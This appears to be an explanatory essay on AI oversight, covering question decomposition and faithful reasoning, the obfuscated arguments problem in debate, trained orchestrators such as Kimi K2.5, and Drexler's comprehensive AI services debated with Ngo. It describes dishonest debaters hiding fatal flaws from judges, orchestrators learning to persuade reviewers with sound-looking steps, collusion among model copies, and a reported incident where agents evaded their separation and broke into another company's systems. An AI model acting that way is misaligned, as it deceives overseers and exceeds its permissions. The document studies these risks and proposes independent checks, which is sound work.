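Language models can write out their reasoning, but their answers may not depend on it. Reasoning is faithful to the extent that it reflects how the model reached its answer. In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) tested whether splitting questions into smaller ones makes reasoning more faithful. They used a model related to Claude 1.3 and 1,200 multiple-choice questions, such as whether one band formed before another.

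Researchers compared ordinary step-by-step reasoning with two ways of asking subquestions. In one, the model answered all the subquestions in a single context. In the other, it answered each in a new context that did not contain the original question, then used those answers to choose a final answer.

| Method | Accuracy | Final answers changed by inserting a mistake | Accuracy lost when the user suggests a wrong answer |
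|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | 86.0% | 9.6% | 21.3 points |
| Subquestions, one context | 85.6% | 28.7% | 29.1 points |
| Subquestions, separate contexts | 81.8% | 33.6% | 9.2 points |

With separate contexts, the model's answers depended more on its written reasoning and followed the user's suggestion less often. The suggestion's weaker effect makes sense, since a copy given only the question of when a band formed does not see the user's opinion. The suggestion still had some effect because the model saw it again when choosing the final answer. In another test, where the correct answer in every worked example was "A", the three methods did not clearly differ.

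The gain in faithfulness came with a drop of about four points in accuracy. A model that follows its subanswers closely will also follow wrong ones, so a subagent's error can easily reach an orchestrator's final result, as often happened in the 2026 tests of delegation.

These measures are indirect, as Radhakrishnan and colleagues acknowledge, and come from one old model. In the newer TraceElephant results, which address a related question, the judging model missed the faulty step in most failures even with complete records. This suggests that a written record is not enough when the steps are long and depend on each other, though it is not a direct test of factored cognition because nobody had designed those systems to be easy to check.

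### Thinking that may not divide

The most basic objection is that some thinking may not split into independent parts. Wu and colleagues give the example of a novel in which love or resentment builds up through details too minor to include in a chapter summary, so the theme disappears before anyone can put it together. Expertise can also be hard to split. Someone who has worked through half a mathematics textbook has ideas and habits that help with the next exercise, and it is unclear how a series of strangers with 15 minutes each could replace that person. An expert also notices when a fact matters without being asked, while a worker who sees only one subquestion may not.

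Christiano and colleagues reply that a split doesn't have to be efficient. If ten copies of a model do even slightly better together than one copy alone, their answer is good enough to train on. The copies can also work one after another, so the task doesn't have to suit parallel work. And the finished model can work on the problem as a whole.

This is a good defence of the method's ability to keep improving a model, but a weaker defence of its safety, because people can no longer check the finished model's work step by step if it solves the problem as a whole. Ought instead replied that workers could first ask how best to approach a problem and then split it accordingly. That might lead to much better splits, but Ought's experiments with people did not get far enough to show this.

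### Errors among steps that look sound

Even if a task divides well, people may not be able to find a mistake in the steps. Barnes and Christiano describe this obfuscated arguments problem in *Debate update*. They were studying debate, a related proposal in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a human judge picks the winner. The debaters break their claims into smaller ones so that the judge only has to examine a small part of the argument. In experiments with people as the debaters, a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal flaw that neither side could locate.

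Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a very large number. Quick tests show that it is the product of smaller primes without revealing what they are. A dishonest debater who wants to deny this picks a number $X$ and makes two claims:

1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor below $X$.
2. RSA-2048 has no prime factor above $X$, apart from possibly itself.

At least one claim must be false, but the honest debater can't say which without knowing something about the factors. If the dishonest debater splits each claim again into smaller ranges, almost none of those ranges will contain a factor, so a judge who examines a few will probably find nothing wrong.

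Barnes and Christiano do not expect this example to defeat debate, because a judge could learn to distrust arguments of this form. They were more worried by the physics questions in their experiments. For every one of these questions, they could build flawed arguments that looked much like honest ones. The dishonest debater keeps adding claims that sound relevant and might well be true. After enough of them, some are probably false, and the debater can use those to support the wrong answer. An honest argument can also be long and depend on every step, so a judge cannot identify a dishonest argument by its length alone.

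Spot checks help little here. If one step in 1,000 is false, checking 50 at random finds it only 5% of the time, and a 90% chance of finding it requires checking 900. High confidence in each step isn't enough either. If a reviewer is 99% sure of each of $n$ steps and the errors are independent, the chance that all of them are right is

$$0.99^n$$

which is about 0.55 for 60 steps and 0.37 for 100.

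How much this matters depends on the task. A wrong founding year in the table of 60 companies affects only one row, but a wrong step in a proof can invalidate the conclusion. Barnes and Christiano conclude that people can trust an argument if it is small enough to check for a single flaw, or if it would take many flaws to make it wrong. They think many important decisions cannot be justified by either kind of argument, and that this may limit iterated amplification as well as debate.

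Letting the AI use larger steps does not solve the problem. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that a computation may be short when written in steps an AI can judge, but impossibly long when written in steps a person can judge. Researchers have since worked on debate rules that would avoid obfuscation, though they disagree about how much difference the results make in practice. Debates could also be limited to kinds of argument in which debaters can reliably find the flaws, but someone would first have to identify those kinds.

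### How trained orchestrators compare

Kimi K2.5's orchestrator uses its subagents much as Hugh uses his copies, but the two systems have different standards for a good split.

In iterated amplification, the way a person splits questions and combines answers defines what counts as a good answer, because there is no other measure. Christiano and colleagues noted that with an external measure of quality, a person wouldn't need to propose the split, and an AI could search for whatever worked best. Moonshot's outcome reward does roughly that by strengthening any split that tends to produce good results, whether or not a person would endorse it.

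When people can check the final result, this may be enough. If all 60 founding years are right, it hardly matters whether anyone approved of how the orchestrator divided the list. But when users give the same model a task without an answer key, such as assessing whether a company is a good investment, they depend on the split to cover the right questions. The model learned to split tasks by training on other ones, where a poor split could still score well.

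The questions are no longer small either. A subagent may take up to 100 steps to complete one assignment. "Find the founding years of these five companies" is easy to read, but checking the reply could mean reading dozens of web pages and deciding whether to count from the founding of a predecessor company. One step in the Conductor's short plans can leave a stronger model to decide the whole approach.

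Factored cognition's separate contexts carry over better to these systems. If the orchestrator leaves the user's guess about a company out of a subagent's instructions, the subagent can't defer to it. One misleading web page also can't directly influence every subagent. But these contexts aren't small. Developers also separate them mainly to save space and time, and may drop the separation when sharing works better, as with Avalon-M1's specialists. In the Hugging Face incident, the agents got around their separation without permission.

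Readable instructions also remain, and they are probably the most useful part. A reviewer can read the orchestrator's assignments and ask whether correct replies would be enough to answer the user's question. In the company example, the reviewer might notice that no instruction defines what counts as a founding. But it can still be unclear from an instruction where the real work happened, as may have been the case when a weak orchestrator scored well on SwarmBench's mathematics problems.

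### Rewarding splits that people can check

To get closer to the original hope that small steps can be checked, training would have to reward the steps as well as the result. It could, for example, reward a subagent when a reviewer can quickly verify its reply. The reviewer would see only the instruction, the reply and the evidence quoted in it, such as the sentence that gives a founding year. Gandhi and colleagues already reward each subagent for succeeding at its own task, but a correct reply can still be hard to check.

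The orchestrator would need a separate reward for how it splits the task. Before any subagent starts, a reviewer could judge whether correct replies to all the assignments would settle the question, much as Ought's judges assessed whether subclaims supported a claim. The reward should also favour getting independent evidence for any step the whole answer depends on, so that a single mistake is less likely to make the answer wrong. If people can't review enough runs, a model could learn to predict their judgments, as the reward model did in the work on book summaries.

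Moonshot phased out its extra rewards for delegating once the habit was established. A developer probably couldn't do the same with a reward for being checkable. Smaller questions and extra evidence use more tokens, and separate contexts somewhat reduced accuracy in the 2023 experiment. If only the outcome counted at the end of training, training would favor dropping these practices wherever they lowered the model's score.

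The orchestrator may also learn to write steps that only look sound. Ought's judges often failed to notice missing evidence, and a model trained on the approval of such judges could learn to exploit this. Developers could watch for this by regularly giving reviewers runs with known errors, including naturally occurring ones, and never using those runs for training. If reviewers approve more runs over time but find fewer of the known errors, the orchestrator is learning from the reward to persuade them.

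## Comprehensive AI services: does one trained planner recreate the single agent?

Factored cognition was meant to make a very capable system's work easier to check. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, questioned whether such a system had to be a single agent. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, he argued that many separate services, each with a limited task, could supply the same range of abilities. He called this comprehensive AI services. He proposed it as an alternative to a picture then common in AI safety, in which developers build an artificial general intelligence (AGI), one agent that can do nearly any mental task, improves itself and pursues its own goals in the world.

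If Drexler was right, nobody needs to build the single agent. Trained orchestrators complicate his argument because they put one policy in charge of the services.

### What counts as a service

According to a summary of Drexler's report quoted by Sotala (2020), a service delivers bounded results for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time. Drexler's main example is translation. A superhuman translator might need to know a lot about history, engineering and psychology, but it would use that knowledge only to translate, and each job would end when the translation was finished.

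Drexler also separates using a service from improving it. Other services, rather than the translator itself, collect data from its many copies, build a better version and test it before release. The collection is "comprehensive" because it includes services that develop new services. In *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, his slides for a 2019 workshop, Drexler describes the model as mostly descriptive and partly prescriptive. He thought AI was already developing this way and that developers should keep to it.

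The summary that Sotala quotes includes among services agents trained by reinforcement learning in episodes, which are separate attempts that each end. Kimi K2.5's orchestrator seems to qualify, since it works on one request at a time and has a step limit.

Many people in AI safety had assumed that a group of very capable agents would act like one large agent. Drexler disputes this. In decision theory, an agent with consistent preferences acts as if it maximises the expected value of some function that scores outcomes, but a group of such agents need not. Suppose three services rank three designs, and the majority decides:

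| Service | First choice | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, a cycle that no scoring function can produce. Drexler adds that services can compete or criticise each other's proposals, and that a client can choose which services to talk to.

His argument is weaker for agents that train together, because a shared reward, such as the one in s³, trains the whole team towards one objective.

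### How Drexler expected services to work together

Drexler expected high-level services to employ narrower ones, and some services to specialise in coordinating others. He also expected developers to use reinforcement learning for both "managerial" systems and those that do the basic work.

One way to match tasks to services is to represent both as lists of numbers, or vectors, and look for the closest match. A common measure of closeness between a task $q$ and a service $k$ is cosine similarity:

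$$\text{similarity} = \frac{q \cdot k}{\lVert q \rVert\,\lVert k \rVert}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and about 0 when they are unrelated. The vector for a request to translate a contract would be close to the vector for a legal translation service. If no service were close enough, the request could go to one that develops new services. This matching is a much smaller job than an orchestrator's because it only chooses which service does a task, without deciding what the tasks are.

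For larger jobs, Drexler spreads the planning over several components. In his example of engineering design, one service talks with people about what they want, and another turns the conversation into a technical specification. A third component generates, simulates and scores designs. People can revise the objectives along the way.

He expected people to keep the most important decisions as well. They may have to let AI systems control a missile defence or a financial trade because people can't react quickly enough, but strategic decisions usually leave time to think. A system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, so people can benefit from its judgement without giving up the choice.

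This works only if the advice is honest, which depends on what training rewards. Suppose a plan is worth $V$ if the client follows it and nothing otherwise, and the client follows it with probability $p$. Rewarding the adviser for what actually happens amounts to rewarding

$$pV$$

If an honest description of a plan worth 10 persuades half of clients, it scores 5 on average, while an exaggerated description that persuades 90% scores 9. Drexler proposes rewarding only $V$, the plan's value if followed. Both descriptions then score 10, so exaggerating gains nothing. He warns that competition between developers may still favour appealing advice over good advice.

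Today's trained orchestrators mostly don't give the user a choice of how to divide the work. K2.5, for example, chooses a division itself and starts immediately.

### Why critics expected agents to win

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, makes a broader argument in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. A tool AI only calculates or advises, leaving people to approve and carry out every action, while an agent AI acts for itself. Branwen expects agents to be more intelligent, more efficient and worth more money because they can act and learn how to learn, and because, in his view, every problem is a reinforcement learning problem. Even answering a factual question involves choosing what to look up next and when to stop, which are the kinds of choices an orchestrator learns to make.

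*Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the companion website to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that training a model to be more effective tends to make it behave more like an agent, and that companies want this because their customers do.

The AI safety researcher Richard Ngo responded to Drexler's proposal in *Comments on CAIS* (January 2019). He agreed that services might replace people in most intellectually difficult jobs well before one system could do nearly everything. But he thought that more powerful services would be harder to make safe, while weaker ones would be harder to combine into something that could compete with a unified agent.

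Ngo doubted that many complex tasks split cleanly. While writing his comments, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it. He couldn't see how one service would understand the ideas and another write about them. He accepted that an advanced system might have separate parts, but he objected to requiring that people specify those parts, or even understand them, when training could find better divisions that no person would think of.

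Ngo also expected services to merge. People use the same mental abilities for most of their work, and if many services need similar abilities, it may be cheaper to put them in one system. Commercial pressure could then remove people from decision-making. A chief executive who can't improve on an AI's strategy has no reason to stay involved, and the company might give the system an open-ended goal such as maximising shareholder value. Ngo reports that Drexler agreed this would be dangerous.

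His most relevant warning today is about a service he called an overseer, which would be trained to combine other services for any task. It would need broad knowledge of the world and probably very long episodes, so that it could carry out complex plans and monitor them. If it had goals of its own, it could use the other services to pursue them, however limited each one was. He wrote this seven years before K2.5, and the overseer he described is close to a trained orchestrator, though nobody has shown that K2.5's orchestrator has goals of its own.

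### Drexler's replies, and what language models changed

Ngo guessed that Drexler would build the overseer itself from bounded services. If so, the two would disagree mainly about whether such a system could compete, which they couldn't settle by arguing about definitions.

Another critic told Drexler that dividing AI into services would either lose what is essential to intelligence or leave one service so general that it posed the whole safety problem by itself. Drexler replied that this objection confused the services model with his separate argument about preventing collusion between very capable systems, which does not assume limits on their intelligence. His reply defends using powerful components but does not answer Ngo's question of how to make each one safe.

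Drexler's stronger reply is about timing. He expected someone to build AGI agents unless others actively prevented it, but he thought people would have, or could easily have, powerful services before then, including security and advisory services that could help contain dangerous agents. Shah's *Comprehensive AI Services as General Intelligence* likewise treats the path of development as the core of the proposal. On that reading, the model can be useful even if unified agents eventually prevail. Ngo partly agreed. He thought a superintelligence made of services was significantly less likely to cause a catastrophe, but considered the model a poor guide to the later period that worried him most.

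Large language models don't exactly match either side's picture. In 2019, Drexler found it hard to imagine what it would mean for one system to generalise across the full range of human knowledge. He later acknowledged that he had expected specialised systems, but that one general model could provide translation, coding and conversation. He wrote that this significantly weakened, but didn't defeat, his argument that an all-purpose agent would be needlessly complex, and that general agents might be easier to build than he had thought.

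But Drexler also pointed out that a general model can play a narrow role. He predicted that the most versatile services would interpret what people want, coordinate other models, and work much like general agents that serve human aims. He expected their structure to make them easier to monitor and correct than a single opaque system. He has since called such arrangements "open agencies", in which people guide the work and delegate planning and implementation to AI systems. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, he argues that people can use structured workflows to steer very advanced AI abilities without autonomous agents that pursue their own agendas.

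The evidence so far partly supports both sides. K2.5 and Avalon-M1 use one model, or close relatives of it, in every role, as one would expect from Ngo's argument about shared abilities. Single agents with larger budgets have often performed nearly as well as teams. But the Conductor gained more from choosing among different models than from directing several copies of GPT-5, which supports Drexler's view that variety is valuable.

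### How one planner can affect every part

Whether a planner concentrates authority is separate from whether it wins in the market. Suppose a manufacturer asks an orchestrator whether to buy one of its suppliers, and training has made the orchestrator prefer clear, positive recommendations. That preference can influence the answer in three ways.

It can affect which questions anyone asks. The orchestrator might assign subagents to study the supplier's products, customers and sales, but not its debts. It can also affect what the subagents know, for instance if the orchestrator tells them that the purchase is nearly settled but not that the buyer is worried about cash. And it can affect how the orchestrator judges the replies. If one subagent mentions a lawsuit, the orchestrator might treat it as a minor detail and leave it out of the summary.

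The recommendation could be bad even if every subagent did its limited task well. An accountant on a human team might ask why nobody had looked at the debts. A subagent that has seen only the sales figures and can reply only to the orchestrator is poorly placed to ask that.

Adding reviewers helps less if they share the orchestrator's weaknesses. Suppose a fraction $c$ of errors are invisible to every copy of a model, and each copy independently misses a fraction $m$ of the rest. The chance that all $k$ reviewers miss an error is

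$$c + (1-c)\,m^k$$

With invented values of $c = 0.05$ and $m = 0.2$, one reviewer misses 24% of errors and three copies together miss 5.8%. Adding more copies never brings the figure below 5%. Three fully independent reviewers that each miss 24% would together miss only 1.4%. Models from different companies probably miss some of the same errors because they learn from similar data, so their real advantage over copies would be smaller.

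Drexler relied on independent services to propose competing plans, review each other and look for flaws, and he considered diversity essential to those checks. If an orchestrator chooses its own reviewers, writes their instructions and decides whether to accept their objections, the review can become another subtask under its control and lose its independence.

### What limits the planner

A planner can have wide authority within one task and none outside it. K2.5's run ends once its orchestrator answers the question about the supplier, and the orchestrator doesn't manage the purchase unless someone asks. This is the most important difference from the AGI agent that Drexler opposed, which pursues goals from one task to the next.

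A limited task does not guarantee limited behaviour. Each agent in the Hugging Face incident had one task and a finite budget, and hundreds of them still broke into another company's systems. Drexler argued that strong optimisation would discourage activity outside the task, but only if the objective was limited in time and scope and the training penalised resource use and unintended effects on people.

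The trained systems meet these conditions only in part. Moonshot limits time but not total work, s³ penalizes token use, and the Conductor's reward does neither. None of the published rewards includes a general penalty for side effects. Solving a maze or a mathematics problem may cause few side effects, but an orchestrator with access to email or a company's servers could cause many.

Limits in the scaffold are more dependable because they don't rely on what the orchestrator learned. If the orchestrator has no tool for sending email and can't find another route, its plans can't include sending one. Users and developers can also set spending limits, require approval before certain actions, or build in a review step that the orchestrator can't skip. But they have an incentive to loosen these limits over time, since the orchestrator can do more valuable work in longer runs with more tools. Moonshot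 raised the limit on tool calls in K2.6, which is a small step in the direction that worried Ngo.

A single planner also gives people one place to check for flaws. A monitor could read all of the orchestrator's instructions about the supplier and notice that none mentions debts. If several agents had settled the plan in messages to each other, the monitor would first have to reconstruct it from those messages. Relying on one planner spreads its flaws, but it can also make them easier to find and correct if someone checks the instructions.

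### Three arrangements

Counting leaders, principals and providers is more useful than counting agents, because the number of agents doesn't show who has authority. Leaders are the agents that make high-level decisions, principals are the people or organisations that give the system instructions, and providers are the companies whose models take part.

| Arrangement | Leaders | Principals | Providers |
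|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator with subagents of its own model (K2.5) | One | One user per task | One |
| Orchestrator with other developers' models (the Conductor) | One | One user per task | Several |
| Leaderless swarm (s³) | Many, since every agent plans for itself | One | One |

The first arrangement comes closest to recreating the single agent. One policy acts as the orchestrator and earlier copies of the same model do the work, so the orchestrator and subagents may share many blind spots. The subagents can't communicate with each other or the user. Drexler objected that treating a group as one entity ignores a client's freedom to choose which member to talk to. The user of K2.5's swarm has little of that freedom, because every reply passes through the orchestrator. The limits on tools and steps still matter, and Moonshot can inspect and retrain both the orchestrator and the subagents.

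Using several providers makes control less concentrated in the planner, but by less than it may seem. A worker from another company can catch an error that the planner would miss, or refuse a request that the planner would accept. But the Conductor decides whether to get a second opinion, which worker to use and what that worker can read. The scaffold then returns the last worker's output as the answer, so an earlier worker's objection may never reach the user. Sakana AI's Fugu product looks like a single model from outside, so the client can't choose which models to consult. The Conductor does sometimes leave the planning to a stronger worker, which shifts some authority to that worker.

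The leaderless swarm has no central agent, but its agents still share one policy. No agent can withhold a question from all the others, and any agent can announce what it has found. But if training has taught them all the same bad habit, no agent is in a position to correct it. In one version of the maze experiment, for example, nearly every agent chose the same first door. People also lose the ability to inspect or stop the system through a single agent. The swarm in the Hugging Face incident had one principal, one provider and several leaders, and when many of its coordinators stopped, others continued some of the work.

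Drexler warned that services working together might develop risky behaviour that nobody intended, and asked for more research on how to avoid it. A leaderless swarm seems more likely to develop such behaviour than a system with one planner. Drexler also considered collusion fragile when systems differ and have opposing roles. Copies of one model that share a reward and can message each other freely lack both protections.

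None of the three arrangements was tested with several principals, whose competing requests could give a planner a different kind of authority. Suppose an orchestrator works for a whole department through a shared chat channel. One manager asks it to cut spending on suppliers, and another asks it to secure deliveries at any price. Unless someone has given it a rule, the orchestrator has to decide whose request comes first. Its bounded task is also harder to define, because its work doesn't end with one person's request.

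In all these cases, the safeguard that best preserves Drexler's idea is a check the planner does not control. The manufacturer could write its own instructions for a model from another provider and send that model the original question, the recommendation and the collected documents. The second model could check whether the debts had been considered, even if the orchestrator had never assigned a subagent to look for them.
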